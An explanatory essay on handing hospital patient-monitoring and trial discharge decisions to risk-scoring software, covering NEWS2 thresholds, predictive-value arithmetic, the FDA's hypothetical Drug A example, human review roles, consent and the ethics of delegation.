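# Delegating Patient Monitoring Decisions to Software, and Who Reviews Them

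## What is decided, and what it means to leave it to software

Patient monitoring is the repeated measurement of a patient's condition, so that staff can act before an illness becomes an emergency. On an ordinary ward, this mostly means that a nurse takes the vital signs every few hours: breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, temperature, blood oxygen level, and whether the patient is awake and making sense. In intensive care, machines take most of these measurements continuously, and each nurse looks after very few patients. No hospital can watch everyone that closely, so staff make monitoring decisions, which are choices about how closely to watch each patient. Software now helps with these choices. At first it added up scores that nurses used to add up by hand, and more recently it has begun to estimate risk from much of the electronic record.

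### The decisions and what they cost

A doctor, usually in the emergency department, first decides whether to admit the patient or send them home. An admitted patient goes to a ward, to intensive care, or sometimes to a high-dependency unit, which provides a level of care between the two. On the ward, a doctor may order continuous heart monitoring (telemetry), in which electrodes on the chest send the heart rhythm to a screen, sometimes on another floor. Someone must also decide how often the nurse takes the patient's vital signs.

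Every increase in monitoring has drawbacks. A patient who does not need an intensive care bed may keep out one who does. The drawbacks of telemetry are better documented. Hilliard, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning cardiac monitoring with American Heart Association Guidelines* that 46% of patients at ten hospitals in the American Midwest had heart monitoring at some point in their stay before the hospitals changed their ordering system. Monitored beds are scarce, so patients can wait for them in the emergency department. Alarms interrupt nurses, and monitored patients sleep badly, worry, and cannot move about freely. *Decreasing Inappropriate Telemetry Use via Nursing-Driven Checklist* (2022) gives reported costs of $34 to $1,400 per patient per day and cites a finding that up to 43% of monitored patients had no appropriate reason for it. The cost range is so wide that it probably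 reflects hospital accounting as much as care. Even checking vital signs at three in the morning has a drawback, because it wakes the patient.

Monitoring a patient too little can delay the detection of deterioration, which can lead to an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a longer stay or death. It can also lead to cardiac arrest, after which typically fewer than a quarter of hospital patients live to go home, according to *Setting the Next Vital Sign Observation Interval as a Learning Objective* (2025). The Royal College of Physicians' *Use RCP early warning score to save patients' lives, NHS trusts urged* reports that in 2017 the English health service's incident database received 100 reports of patients who died after a deterioration that staff may not have recognised or acted on, but cautions that some might have died anyway. It is hard to establish how much harm the delay itself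 does. Several studies link delayed escalation to higher mortality, but Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* that staff may have held back from escalating some patients' care because further treatment was no longer appropriate.

### From measurements to action

A risk score is a number, computed from patient data, that estimates the chance of a specific bad event within a specific period. An early warning score is a risk score for deterioration on the ward. English hospitals use NEWS2, which a nurse can calculate by hand using a single chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The nurse takes six measurements, scores each from 0 to 3 according to how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

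A patient might be breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), with an oxygen saturation of 94% on ordinary air (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 95 (1) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1), and be fully alert (0). No single reading is dramatic, but the points total 6. If the nurse starts oxygen and the saturation rises to 96%, the patient loses the point for saturation but gains two for being on oxygen. The score rises to 7 even though the saturation has improved, because the patient needs oxygen to reach that level.

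A threshold is the score at which staff treat the patient differently. On the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), a score of 0 calls for vital signs at least every 12 hours, and a score of 1 to 4 calls for them at least every 4 to 6 hours, plus an assessment by a nurse. At 5 or 6, vital signs must be checked at least hourly, and a clinician trained in acute illness must come urgently. A score of 3 on any one measurement also calls for hourly checks and a medical review. At 7, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, who consider a move to high dependency or intensive care. A single point therefore moves the patient in the example from hourly to continuous monitoring.

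The College's working group chose the thresholds of 5 and 7 by looking at how often each possible threshold would set off an alert and how well it picked out patients who later died. Neither number marks a physiological boundary. A lower threshold risked overwhelming hospitals with alerts, and a higher one risked missing the chance to intervene early. Even with the chosen values, the College expected about 20% of all sets of vital signs in a typical large hospital to reach 5, and about 10% to reach 7. In practice, nurses depart from the prescribed monitoring intervals more as the risk rises, because they also weigh their workload and what they see at the bedside.

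The College calls the score an aid to judgement. A clinician who is worried about a patient should escalate (arrange closer monitoring or treatment) whatever the score. A clinician who thinks the score is too high consults a senior colleague, and staff who decide not to act on a score should write down why. Falling scores also support reducing monitoring, with fewer checks, a move to a less closely watched bed, and eventually discharge.

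The points in NEWS2 rest largely on expert opinion. For a machine-learned score, a computer fits the weights to the records of past patients. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to 32,787 admissions to a hospital in Wigan, England. The model uses blood tests as well as vital signs, along with highs, lows and trends over the previous 12 hours, and recalculates the risk as new results come in. The trends matter because a patient who always breathes fast will set off NEWS2 day after day without getting worse. The model has amber and red alert thresholds. At red, 60% of its alerts were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2 scores of 7 or more.

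That is a large gap, but it comes from past records at the hospital whose own staff built the model, and they deliberately set the red threshold high to limit alerts. Staff also lose a way to check the score. A nurse can redo the NEWS2 sum in half a minute and see which measurement drove it up, but nobody can do that at the bedside with a model of this kind.

### How often the score is right

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate in the next day, and uses software that sorts them as follows. The counts are invented.

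| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Labelled low risk | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Among patients who will have the event, sensitivity is the share the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Among those who will not, specificity is the share it leaves unflagged, 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, 40 of 135, or about 30%. (The 60% and 16% from Wigan are figures of this sort.) The negative predictive value is the share of patients labelled low risk who stay free of the event, 855 of 865, or almost 99%. The other 10 patients labelled low risk are misses, who deteriorate although their label means that staff can supposedly watch them less closely.

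That 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled all 1,000 patients low risk would have a negative predictive value of 95% and would catch none of those who deteriorate. Negative predictive value also depends on how many patients deteriorate. On a ward where 200 in 1,000 do, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would miss 40 patients instead of 10, and its negative predictive value would drop to about 95%.

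How far ahead the label has to hold also matters. Lo Conte, Fruscoloni and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration*, studied 2,108 patients in the general medicine department of a hospital in Siena, half of them over 80. Among those who arrived with a NEWS2 of 4 or less, 20.9% later reached 7 or more, and 9.4% died in hospital. But half of those who reached 7 took more than five days to do so, and their low score may well have been right on the day of admission. Nurses keep repeating the score because a low one is weak evidence of how a patient will be five days later.

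### Four degrees of delegation

"Leaving it to software" can mean quite different arrangements. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, sorts medical software by the part the physician still plays. In the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, a risk score that a physician takes into account is "augmentative", while software that reaches clinical conclusions by itself is "autonomous", at one of three levels. On a ward this gives four degrees:

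1. The software informs. At Nottingham's two large hospitals the electronic chart computes NEWS2, and a team of coordinating nurses watches the scores and decides when a doctor should see the patient.
2. The software recommends and a clinician must confirm. It might propose taking a patient's vital signs every 12 hours instead of every 4, and the old interval stands until a nurse or doctor accepts.
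3. The software acts unless a clinician stops it. At a community hospital in York, Pennsylvania, orders for heart monitoring expire at noon on the second day unless a doctor renews them.
4. The software acts alone. It might page the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient may be deteriorating, as soon as a score crosses the threshold, with no nurse deciding whether the call is warranted.

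"Alone" refers only to the moment when the software acts. At the Association's highest level, a physician still reviews how the software performs, typically over many interventions, and can step in.

The York hospital made monitoring orders expire after a set time, without using a risk score, and its results give some idea of how a default can affect ordering. Al Janabi, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Non-ICU Telemetry Overutilization*, compared the sixteen weeks before the change with the sixteen weeks after it and found that the median number of monitoring orders per trainee doctor fell from 23.5 to 10.5. The hospital also taught the trainees the guidelines and gave them reminder cards, so the drop can't all be attributed to the expiry rule. No one measured what happened to the patients.

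Software may have more or less authority in practice than it has officially. A doctor with forty recommendations to confirm before lunch may simply accept them all, an example of what psychologists call automation bias. The software is then in effect making the decisions, even though its official role is only to recommend.

### Who can review, and when

A person can check each output before it takes effect, which is case-by-case review, or people can look back over decisions already in force, which is an audit. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work in a similar way, into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the software performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. For monitoring decisions the possible reviewers are these:

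| Reviewer | What they can check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | The score against the patient in the bed | At every round of vital signs |
| Treating physician | The output against the diagnosis and treatment plan | When a nurse calls, or on the daily round |
| Remote nurse | Scores from many wards on one screen | Continuously, before calling anyone out |
| Trial investigator | Whether a participant in a drug trial may go home after a dose | Before the participant leaves |
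| Hospital committee | Misses, false alarms and overrides | Before purchase, then at audits |
| Manufacturer | Performance across hospitals | Before release, and after updates or complaints |
| Regulator | The manufacturer's evidence and reports of harm | Before sale, and after incidents |

An override is a clinician's decision to act against the software's output. The nurses, the physician and the investigator can still help the current patient, while a committee, a manufacturer or a regulator mostly protects later ones. But these organizations can detect problems that can't be seen from a single patient's care, such as drift. Drift is a change in patients, practice or equipment that makes a model perform differently than it did when its makers tested it.

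Being named in the table does not guarantee that a person can prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A nurse would be in that position if she had to approve low-risk labels with no time to visit the patients and no information beyond the label. The bedside nurse in Nottingham has more power because she can override a trigger for urgent assessment.

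### Why watching less differs from watching more

In the example of 1,000 invented patients, each of the 95 false alarms brings a person to the bedside, who examines the patient, finds nothing much and leaves. This wastes time, and if it happens often enough, staff stop hurrying. But the person who responds discovers the error within minutes, whereas no alarm sends anyone to check on the 10 patients who were missed.

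The effect on those 10 patients depends on how the hospital uses the software. If it uses the software only to flag patients for extra attention, the 10 still get their usual rounds and are no worse off than before the hospital bought it, provided that staff do not become less watchful when it raises no alert. If the hospital uses it to take patients off monitors or space out their checks, the 10 get less attention than they would have had without it, just when they need more.

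Some evidence suggests that staff do relax when the score is low. In *Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Gonem, Draicchio and colleagues (2024) reviewed 374 cardiac arrests in Nottingham and judged that 126 of the patients had needed an urgent assessment in the preceding day. NEWS2 had reached its threshold in 106 of these patients and stayed below it in 20. Staff carried out the assessment for 84% of those who reached the threshold and 65% of those who did not. The second group was small, the difference was barely significant, and the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Still, Gonem and colleagues think a low score may sometimes have given the ward a false sense of security.

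Reviewing a reduction is also harder. In the table of invented counts, about one in three flagged patients is a real case, but a reviewer would have to examine about 86 patients labelled low risk to find one missed case, and that patient may look well at the time. I would be surprised if many reviewers stayed alert at that rate.

If review fails, the problem won't be discovered until the next measurement. In the Nottingham cases, the median gap between sets of vital signs was a little under four hours, and the last set was taken a median of 112 minutes before the arrest. With checks every 12 hours, the last set would often have been taken much earlier.

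Less monitoring also leaves less evidence of what went wrong. The ten Midwestern hospitals introduced an ordering tool that prompted clinicians to give a reason for heart monitoring and to re-order it after the recommended time if they still wanted it. The share of patients with any monitoring fell from 46% to 38%. Hilliard and colleagues found that the odds of a patient having low blood pressure while off the monitor rose by about a fifth, but deaths did not increase, which is reassuring. They also found that the odds of a recorded episode of very slow heartbeat fell by a quarter. Nobody can tell from the hospitals' records whether fewer patients had such episodes or fewer were on a monitor when they did.

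## The FDA's example: which trial participants can go home after a dose

Drug trials raise the same question about watching people less closely, but it is harder to answer because nobody yet knows how dangerous the drug is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs can be sold in the United States. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes a hypothetical trial in which a model's output alone determines who goes home after a dose. The document is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA uses the example to show how to rate the risk of relying on a model, and neither recommends the plan nor rules it out.

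### Drug A

In the FDA's example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk, so the sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) proposes using a model to sort participants by risk in the next one. High-risk participants would stay in hospital, and low-risk participants would go home with outpatient monitoring.

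Sending participants home after a dose saves the sponsor the cost of a hospital bed. It may also help recruit people with jobs or small children, who might refuse to join a trial that keeps them in overnight. But the FDA does not say what outpatient monitoring would involve, and participants' safety depends on it. A participant wearing a sensor that alerts a nurse is much safer than one who has only a phone number to call.

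The model uses baseline characteristics and laboratory values, apparently all collected before the dose, so it has no information about how a participant is responding to the drug. A participant labeled low-risk would keep that label even if their temperature started to climb three hours after the dose.

### The seven steps

The FDA proposes seven steps for establishing whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. It applies only the first three to Drug A, because the right tests depend on details that an invented case does not have. Its advice for steps 4 to 7 is general, and this section applies it to Drug A.

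In step 1, the sponsor states the question that the model will help to answer. Here, the question is which participants are at low enough risk to skip inpatient monitoring. In step 2, the sponsor defines the "context of use", meaning what the model does and what other evidence will count toward the answer (for Drug A, none).

Step 3 is to rate the model risk, which the FDA derives from two ratings. Model influence is how much the decision rests on the model's output compared with other evidence. It is high for Drug A because the output alone determines where a participant spends the night. Decision consequence is how much harm follows if the decision is wrong. This is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction where nobody can treat it properly. The model risk is therefore high.

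The FDA tells sponsors to rate the decision consequence without regard to how they use the model. An accurate model for Drug A would therefore have the same decision consequence as an inaccurate one, since the reaction would be just as dangerous. A sponsor that wants a lower risk rating has to reduce the model's influence.

In a second invented case, the manufacturer of Drug B, an injectable drug sold in vials, uses an AI camera system to check how full every vial is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by other means, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

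Sampling would do less for Drug A. The sponsor could keep a random tenth of the low-risk group in hospital, which would be a good way to find out how often the label is wrong but would not protect the people at home. A manufacturer can hold back a batch when the sample fails, but by the time a sampled participant reacts, others may already have taken the drug and gone home.

The FDA mentions in a footnote that some methods of rating risk also consider how easily people can detect the harm. Its own two ratings leave this out, although it matters a great deal here. A nurse would probably notice the reaction on a ward, but a participant at home would have to notice it themselves and might be asleep.

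In step 4, the sponsor writes a plan for testing the model. The plan describes the model, the data used to build it and the test data, which should be independent, for example from a different trial. It also gives a confidence interval for every performance figure. If a clinician takes part in the decision, the sponsor should test the clinician and the model together. The sponsor should also consider whether the test data resemble the new trial. For Drug A they might not, because the new trial could use a higher dose or sicker participants, and because staff in the earlier trials may have treated reactions before they became severe.

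The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models and may ask for more information about them, but it does not say how many wrong low-risk labels would be too many. Citeline's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development* reports that the FDA's draft guidance drew more than a hundred commenters. Many called it a good start but asked for clearer advice, with case studies and metrics.

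Step 5 is to carry out the plan, and step 6 is to report the results and any departures from the plan. Sponsors may have to submit this report or may only have to keep it in case the FDA asks for it, so the FDA urges them to discuss early on which applies. The seven steps are recommendations, and sponsors may take another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

In step 7, the sponsor and the FDA consider whether the model is adequate. If either thinks it is not, the FDA lists five things the sponsor can do. For Drug A they might look like this:

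1. Add other evidence, so that the model's output no longer settles the matter alone. An investigator could examine participants eight hours after the dose and send home only those with both a low-risk label and normal readings.
2. Test the model more rigorously, or train it on more data, perhaps from another trial of the drug.
3. Add controls that limit the harm. Low-risk participants could spend the night in a hotel next to the hospital.
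4. Try a different kind of model.
5. Give up the proposed use or change it. Everyone could stay for 24 hours, with the model picking out those who need more frequent checks.

In the last version, the model would add attention. Options 2 and 4 may produce a better model, but the decision would still depend only on its output, and a sponsor would need many participants to show that this was safe.

### A thousand participants

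Suppose 1,000 people take Drug A, 5% of them will have the reaction, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. These figures are invented because the FDA gives none. Of the 50 people who will react, the model flags 45 and misses 5. Of the 950 who will not, it flags 285 and labels 665 low risk. So 330 people stay in hospital and 670 go home, including the 5 the model missed, who will have the reaction there.

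The negative predictive value is 665 out of 670, or 99.3%. The sponsor could truthfully report either that more than 99% of the people it sent home were fine or that one in ten life-threatening reactions happened at home.

| Plan | Participants sent home | Reactions at home | Reactions in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Model with a cautious threshold (sensitivity 98%, specificity 40%) | 381 | 1 | 49 |
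| Model as above (sensitivity 90%, specificity 70%) | 670 | 5 | 45 |
| 670 people go home by lottery | 670 | 33 or 34 | 16 or 17 |
| Everyone goes home | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The model is clearly useful, since choosing participants at random would lead to about seven times as many reactions at home, but it may not be useful enough. If one in five reactions at home proved fatal, the sponsor would be accepting one death for every 670 nights in hospital saved. The cautious threshold saves 289 fewer nights than the original one and prevents 4 reactions at home, or about 72 extra nights in hospital per reaction prevented. Most people would probably accept that trade when the reaction can kill, but someone still has to choose the threshold, because calculation alone can't settle it.

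Other evidence could reduce the number of missed reactions that happen at home. If everyone stays for eight hours and 60% of reactions begin in that time, 3 of the 5 missed reactions would happen on the ward and 2 at home. The benefit could be smaller if the people the model misses also tend to react late. A doctor's examination before the dose would probably help less than the eight-hour wait, because it would rely on much the same information as the model.

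### How many people it takes to show that a label is safe

A sponsor might want to show that fewer than 1% of the participants labelled low risk will have the reaction. The statistical rule of three gives the number of people it needs. If each low-risk participant has a probability *p* of reacting, the chance that *n* of them all stay free of the reaction is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

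(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. With 300 low-risk participants and no reactions, the upper limit is therefore 3/300, or 1%.

Early trials are much smaller than this. The FDA's regulations describe phase 1 trials, usually the first in humans, as generally having 20 to 80 participants, and phase 2 trials as usually having no more than several hundred. The model in the example labels 67% of people low risk, so a sponsor would need about 450 participants to get 300 with that label.

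With 80 participants, the model would label about 54 low-risk. If none of them reacted, their true reaction rate could still be as high as 5.4%, above the 5% average for all participants. So even a perfect result in a phase 1 trial could come from a model that can't tell low-risk participants from the others. Sensitivity would be even harder to establish, because only about 4 of the 80 would react. If the model flagged all 4, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 47%.

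Even a good model could easily fail the test. In the example, the true rate among low-risk participants is 0.75%, which is below 1%, but the chance of seeing no reactions in 300 of them is only about 11%. With one reaction, the sponsor would need about 475 low-risk participants to show that the rate is below 1%, and with two, about 630. With the example's 5 reactions among 670 people, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.6%.

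A sponsor can collect this evidence without sending anyone home. It could run the model in the background while everyone stays in hospital, then count the reactions among participants labelled low risk. It could also pool data from several past trials, since all the earlier participants in the Drug A case stayed for 24 hours. But records used to build the model cannot also be used to test it independently, and a trial at a lower dose may be a poor guide to the next trial.

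### The nearest real counterpart

Cytokine release syndrome, a complication of some newer cancer treatments, resembles the Drug A reaction. These treatments include CAR-T therapy, in which a laboratory alters a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer, and bispecific antibodies, which are drugs that attach immune cells to cancer cells. Either treatment can set off a surge of inflammatory signals that causes fever and, in severe cases, very low blood pressure and failing lungs. Doctors can usually treat the syndrome if they catch it in time, so knowing in advance who is at risk would be very useful.

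In *Identification of Predictive Biomarkers for Cytokine Release Syndrome after Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-cell Therapy for Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, Teachey and colleagues (2016) measured blood proteins in 51 patients and found that a combination of three could predict who would develop severe cytokine release syndrome. In *Kinetics and biomarkers of severe cytokine release syndrome after CD19 chimeric antigen receptor–modified T-cell therapy*, Hay and colleagues (2017) studied 133 adults, ten of whom had life-threatening or fatal reactions. A rule that checked for a high fever in the first 36 hours, and then for a high level of one blood protein, identified all ten and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others.

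The ten-out-of-ten result is impressive, but a rule with a true sensitivity of 74% would achieve it about one time in twenty, and Hay and colleagues had fitted the rule to these same patients. The rule also relies on measurements taken after the treatment, so the patient would already have spent many hours under observation by the time a doctor could apply it. It might therefore help guide early treatment, but the Drug A model would have to sort people before anything had happened to them.

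Some cancer centres give CAR-T therapy to outpatients. They tend to consider which product the patient is getting, how much cancer there is, the patient's general health, whether a relative can stay with them and how close they live, and they bring patients back for frequent checks. No centre appears to rely on a model's output alone. Fixed rules are another option. When the FDA approved the bispecific antibody teclistamab in 2022, the prescribing information called for 48 hours in hospital after each of the first, gradually increasing doses. Such a rule keeps many people in hospital who turn out not to need it, but staff can apply it without predicting anything about the individual patient.

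### Who could catch a mistake

The main international standard for running trials, ICH E6(R3), divides responsibility for participants' safety among several people and organisations. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug industry associations, adopted it in January 2025. National regulators such as the FDA also have their own powers.

| Reviewer | Main role | Could they stop a wrongly labelled participant from going home? |
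|---|---|---|
| Investigator, the doctor in charge at a trial site | Looks after participants and makes medical decisions | Yes, with enough time, information and authority |
| Medical monitor, a physician working for the sponsor | Advises investigators and reviews safety reports | Only if the investigator asks |
| Ethics board | Reviews the trial plan and consent form before the trial, then checks on it at intervals | No, but it can reject the plan |
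| Data monitoring committee, where there is one | Reviews results as they accumulate | No, but it can recommend stopping after a reaction at home |
| FDA | Reviews the plan before the trial and receives reports of serious reactions | No, but it can halt the trial |

The Drug A plan, in which the model's output alone determines who can go home, is hard to reconcile with the investigator's role. Under ICH E6(R3), the investigator remains responsible for participants' medical care and may depart from the trial plan to remove an immediate hazard. But that exception would hardly cover a participant who is labelled low-risk and feels well an hour after the dose, even if the investigator is worried about them. The plan would need to state that the investigator can keep anyone in hospital for any medical reason. The decision would then no longer depend only on the model's output, and the sponsor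 would have to test how well investigators and the model perform together.

In its comments on the FDA's draft, the National Health Council, an American association whose members include many patient organisations, named risk stratification (sorting people by risk, as the Drug A model does) among the high-consequence decisions that should have a human in the loop. It said clinicians or regulators should be able to verify the output, put it in context and override it where appropriate. The council also wanted sponsors to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and to show how the model performs in different groups of patients. The request for results by group is reasonable but hard to meet in an early trial. If 80 people are too few to test the label overall, sponsors will learn almost nothing about how it works for older women from 15 women over 65.

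The FDA already insists on human review of AI output in drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, saying that an expert from the company's quality unit must review and authorise any output from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. His remarks echoed a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write its product specifications and procedures. It would be odd to require human sign-off for a production document but not for a decision to send someone home after a dose of a dangerous drug. However, the manufacturing rules are binding and specifically give this job to a quality unit, whereas the Drug A case only illustrates how to rate risk.

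An investigator's signature may not achieve much anyway. The National Law Review piece notes that the FDA has not made clear how much review is enough. As on the ward, wrong labels would be rare (1 in 134 here), and an investigator would have little chance of spotting them without new information, such as readings taken after the dose.

### What participants should know

The FDA says in a footnote that its draft does not cover the protection of human subjects, but that sponsors should still consider it where it applies. In another footnote, it reminds them that existing rules on informed consent, ethics review and investigational drugs still apply. Sponsors therefore get no advice on what to tell participants who would go home based on the model's output. The draft also does not cover whether the model legally counts as a medical device.

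The consent rules require researchers to describe the trial's procedures, identify any that are experimental, and explain the foreseeable risks. Under any sensible reading, that would include telling participants that a model decides where they spend the night. Participants would also want to know how often the model is wrong. Using the invented figures, researchers could write in the consent form that about 1 in 130 people sent home will have the reaction there. They should also state how many people the sponsor tested the model on, because "no reactions so far" is much weaker evidence after 54 people than after 600.

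Participants also need to know what the reaction feels like, whom to call and how quickly help would arrive. The wording matters, because someone just told they are "low risk" may try to sleep off a fever. Participants should also know whether they can choose to stay. Letting them stay would reduce the sponsor's savings, but everyone who went home would at least have accepted the risk. Their consent alone would not make the risk acceptable, and the ethics board would still have to consider whether the sponsor was exposing people to danger mainly to save money.

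### Where the guidance stands

The federal government's repository listed the FDA guidance as a draft in late July, and it appears still to be a draft in December 2026. Anyone looking for a final version may need to search for "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", because the FDA began using the new term in new public documents in November, under an executive order of September 2026. Older documents keep the old term until their next substantive revision, and the definition of the technology has not changed.

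It is hard to say when the final version will come. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's named contact for the 2025 draft, told her it was unclear who was now leading the FDA's work on AI. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. The drug centre's agenda now includes planned guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. That guidance could cover a model like the one for Drug A, but the agenda does not commit the centre to publishing it.

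The FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), have agreed on ten general principles for using AI to generate evidence at every stage of a drug's life. The FDA (2026) announced them in a January letter to colleagues abroad. The headings in the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include "human-centric by design", a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and life cycle management. A sponsor could agree with all of these principles and still not know whether an investigator had to approve each discharge.

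The EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle has a category that fits the case better, "high patient risk", which covers systems that affect patient safety. The paper separates this from "high regulatory impact", which concerns the effect on a regulator's decisions. The distinction is useful because the Drug A model could harm someone on the first night of the trial, long before any regulator used the results to decide whether to approve the drug.

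A pilot programme that the FDA proposed in April 2026 could produce a real version of the case. In *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), the FDA asked for comments on how to test AI in early trials, and listed safety monitoring and stratifying patients by biomarkers among the possible uses. It said it would apply the considerations in the 2025 draft, so the draft may influence trials before it is final. The FDA also asked what part investigators and patient groups should play in governing AI and how to measure participants' trust, but not what participants should be told.

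The FDA (2026) extended the comment period in late May. By July, companies and academics had asked the agency to clarify the pilot's aims and set up a governance structure with specific metrics and goals, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. One of the FDA's questions was how to assess AI's effect on the rate of adverse events. For Drug A, that rate would be a poor measure, because sending people home does not change how many react. A pilot would need to record where each participant was when the reaction began and how long treatment took to reach them.

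## The ethical arguments for and against delegation

Calculations like those for Drug A can estimate how often software would be wrong, but people who agree on the estimate can still disagree about whether to let the software decide. Psychologists, philosophers and medical associations have argued about this for decades, mostly in general terms. Their arguments are easier to judge when applied to one patient.

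Joan Pritchard, a hypothetical patient, is 78, lives alone, and came into hospital three days ago with pneumonia. This morning her temperature is normal and she no longer needs oxygen. The hospital's software estimates that if she goes home today, she has a 1.5% chance of dying or needing intensive care within a week. That is below the hospital's 2% threshold, so she gets a low-risk label. Under a plan the hospital is considering, it would discharge her on the basis of that label alone. Eleven people in the emergency department are waiting for a bed.

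Two facts are missing from her record. During the night she told a nurse that she felt "not right", and the nurse was busy and did not write it down. Her daughter, who had promised to stay with her, has just rung the ward to say she can't come.

### Accuracy

The oldest argument for delegation comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the two methods. In the clinical method, people think informally about the data and perhaps talk it over. In the mechanical method, they put the data through a fixed procedure, such as an equation. The argument for using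 the equation on Joan goes like this:

1. A hospital should base its monitoring decisions on the most accurate predictions it can get.
2. Statistical rules predict at least as accurately as clinicians do.
3. Therefore a hospital with a good statistical rule should base its monitoring decisions on that rule.

The second premise has a lot of support. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others the two were about equal, so the evidence that mechanical prediction is rarely worse is stronger than the evidence that it is much better. The result is also an average over many kinds of prediction, so Joan's hospital can't use it to determine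 whether its software is better than its doctors at choosing whom to send home.

Meehl himself accepted one exception. If an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and somebody then learns that he has broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with the equation. The phone call from Joan's daughter is similar, because it matters a great deal and the software doesn't have that information. But in 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many of them. For every doctor who keeps Joan in because of the phone call, several may keep other patients in on a hunch, and some may send home a patient the software would have kept.

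### The harm of refusing

A hospital can also harm patients by turning down a better predictor. In guidance published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2022), an expert group of the World Health Organization (WHO) argued that if machines can make a decision faster and more accurately, leaving it to humans can lead to avoidable illness and death without any benefit. Not using the technology could then be blameworthy, especially once other hospitals have adopted it.

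Suppose that of every 1,000 patients whom doctors send home, 14 die or need intensive care within a week, and that of every 1,000 whom the software would send home, 8 would. By keeping the doctors in charge, the hospital accepts 6 more of these outcomes per 1,000 discharges. These cases are hard to identify because nobody writes in a patient's notes that the software would have kept the patient in hospital. The WHO group also observed that the public expects machines to be perfect but accepts that humans make mistakes.

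The hospital would need good evidence for those figures, and the group asked for "compelling clinical evidence" before humans cede a decision. Even with that evidence, the argument only shows that the hospital should *use* the software. A doctor could read Joan's score and then decide. To justify discharging her on the label alone, the hospital would also have to show that the doctor's involvement makes the results worse or costs more than it is worth. That may be true if doctors make too many exceptions, but accuracy studies that compare doctors alone with rules alone can't show it.

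### Watching everyone, and treating them alike

Software can recalculate every patient's risk whenever a new measurement arrives, day or night. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) contrast this with clinicians, who have competing pressures and are prone to clinical inertia. Clinical inertia means leaving a treatment unchanged when the patient's condition has changed. They add that inertia is not always harmful, since a doctor who waits may avoid overreacting.

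Software can monitor a patient constantly, which is a good reason to let it call for extra attention but does little to justify letting it decide on a discharge. Once Joan is at home, nobody takes her vital signs, so the software has no new data with which to update its assessment.

The software also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. Aegisdottir (2006) calls statistical prediction "potentially 100% reproducible". This is a kind of fairness, because Joan's chance of a bed would not depend on whether the doctor on duty was tired or whether she had a relative willing to make a fuss.

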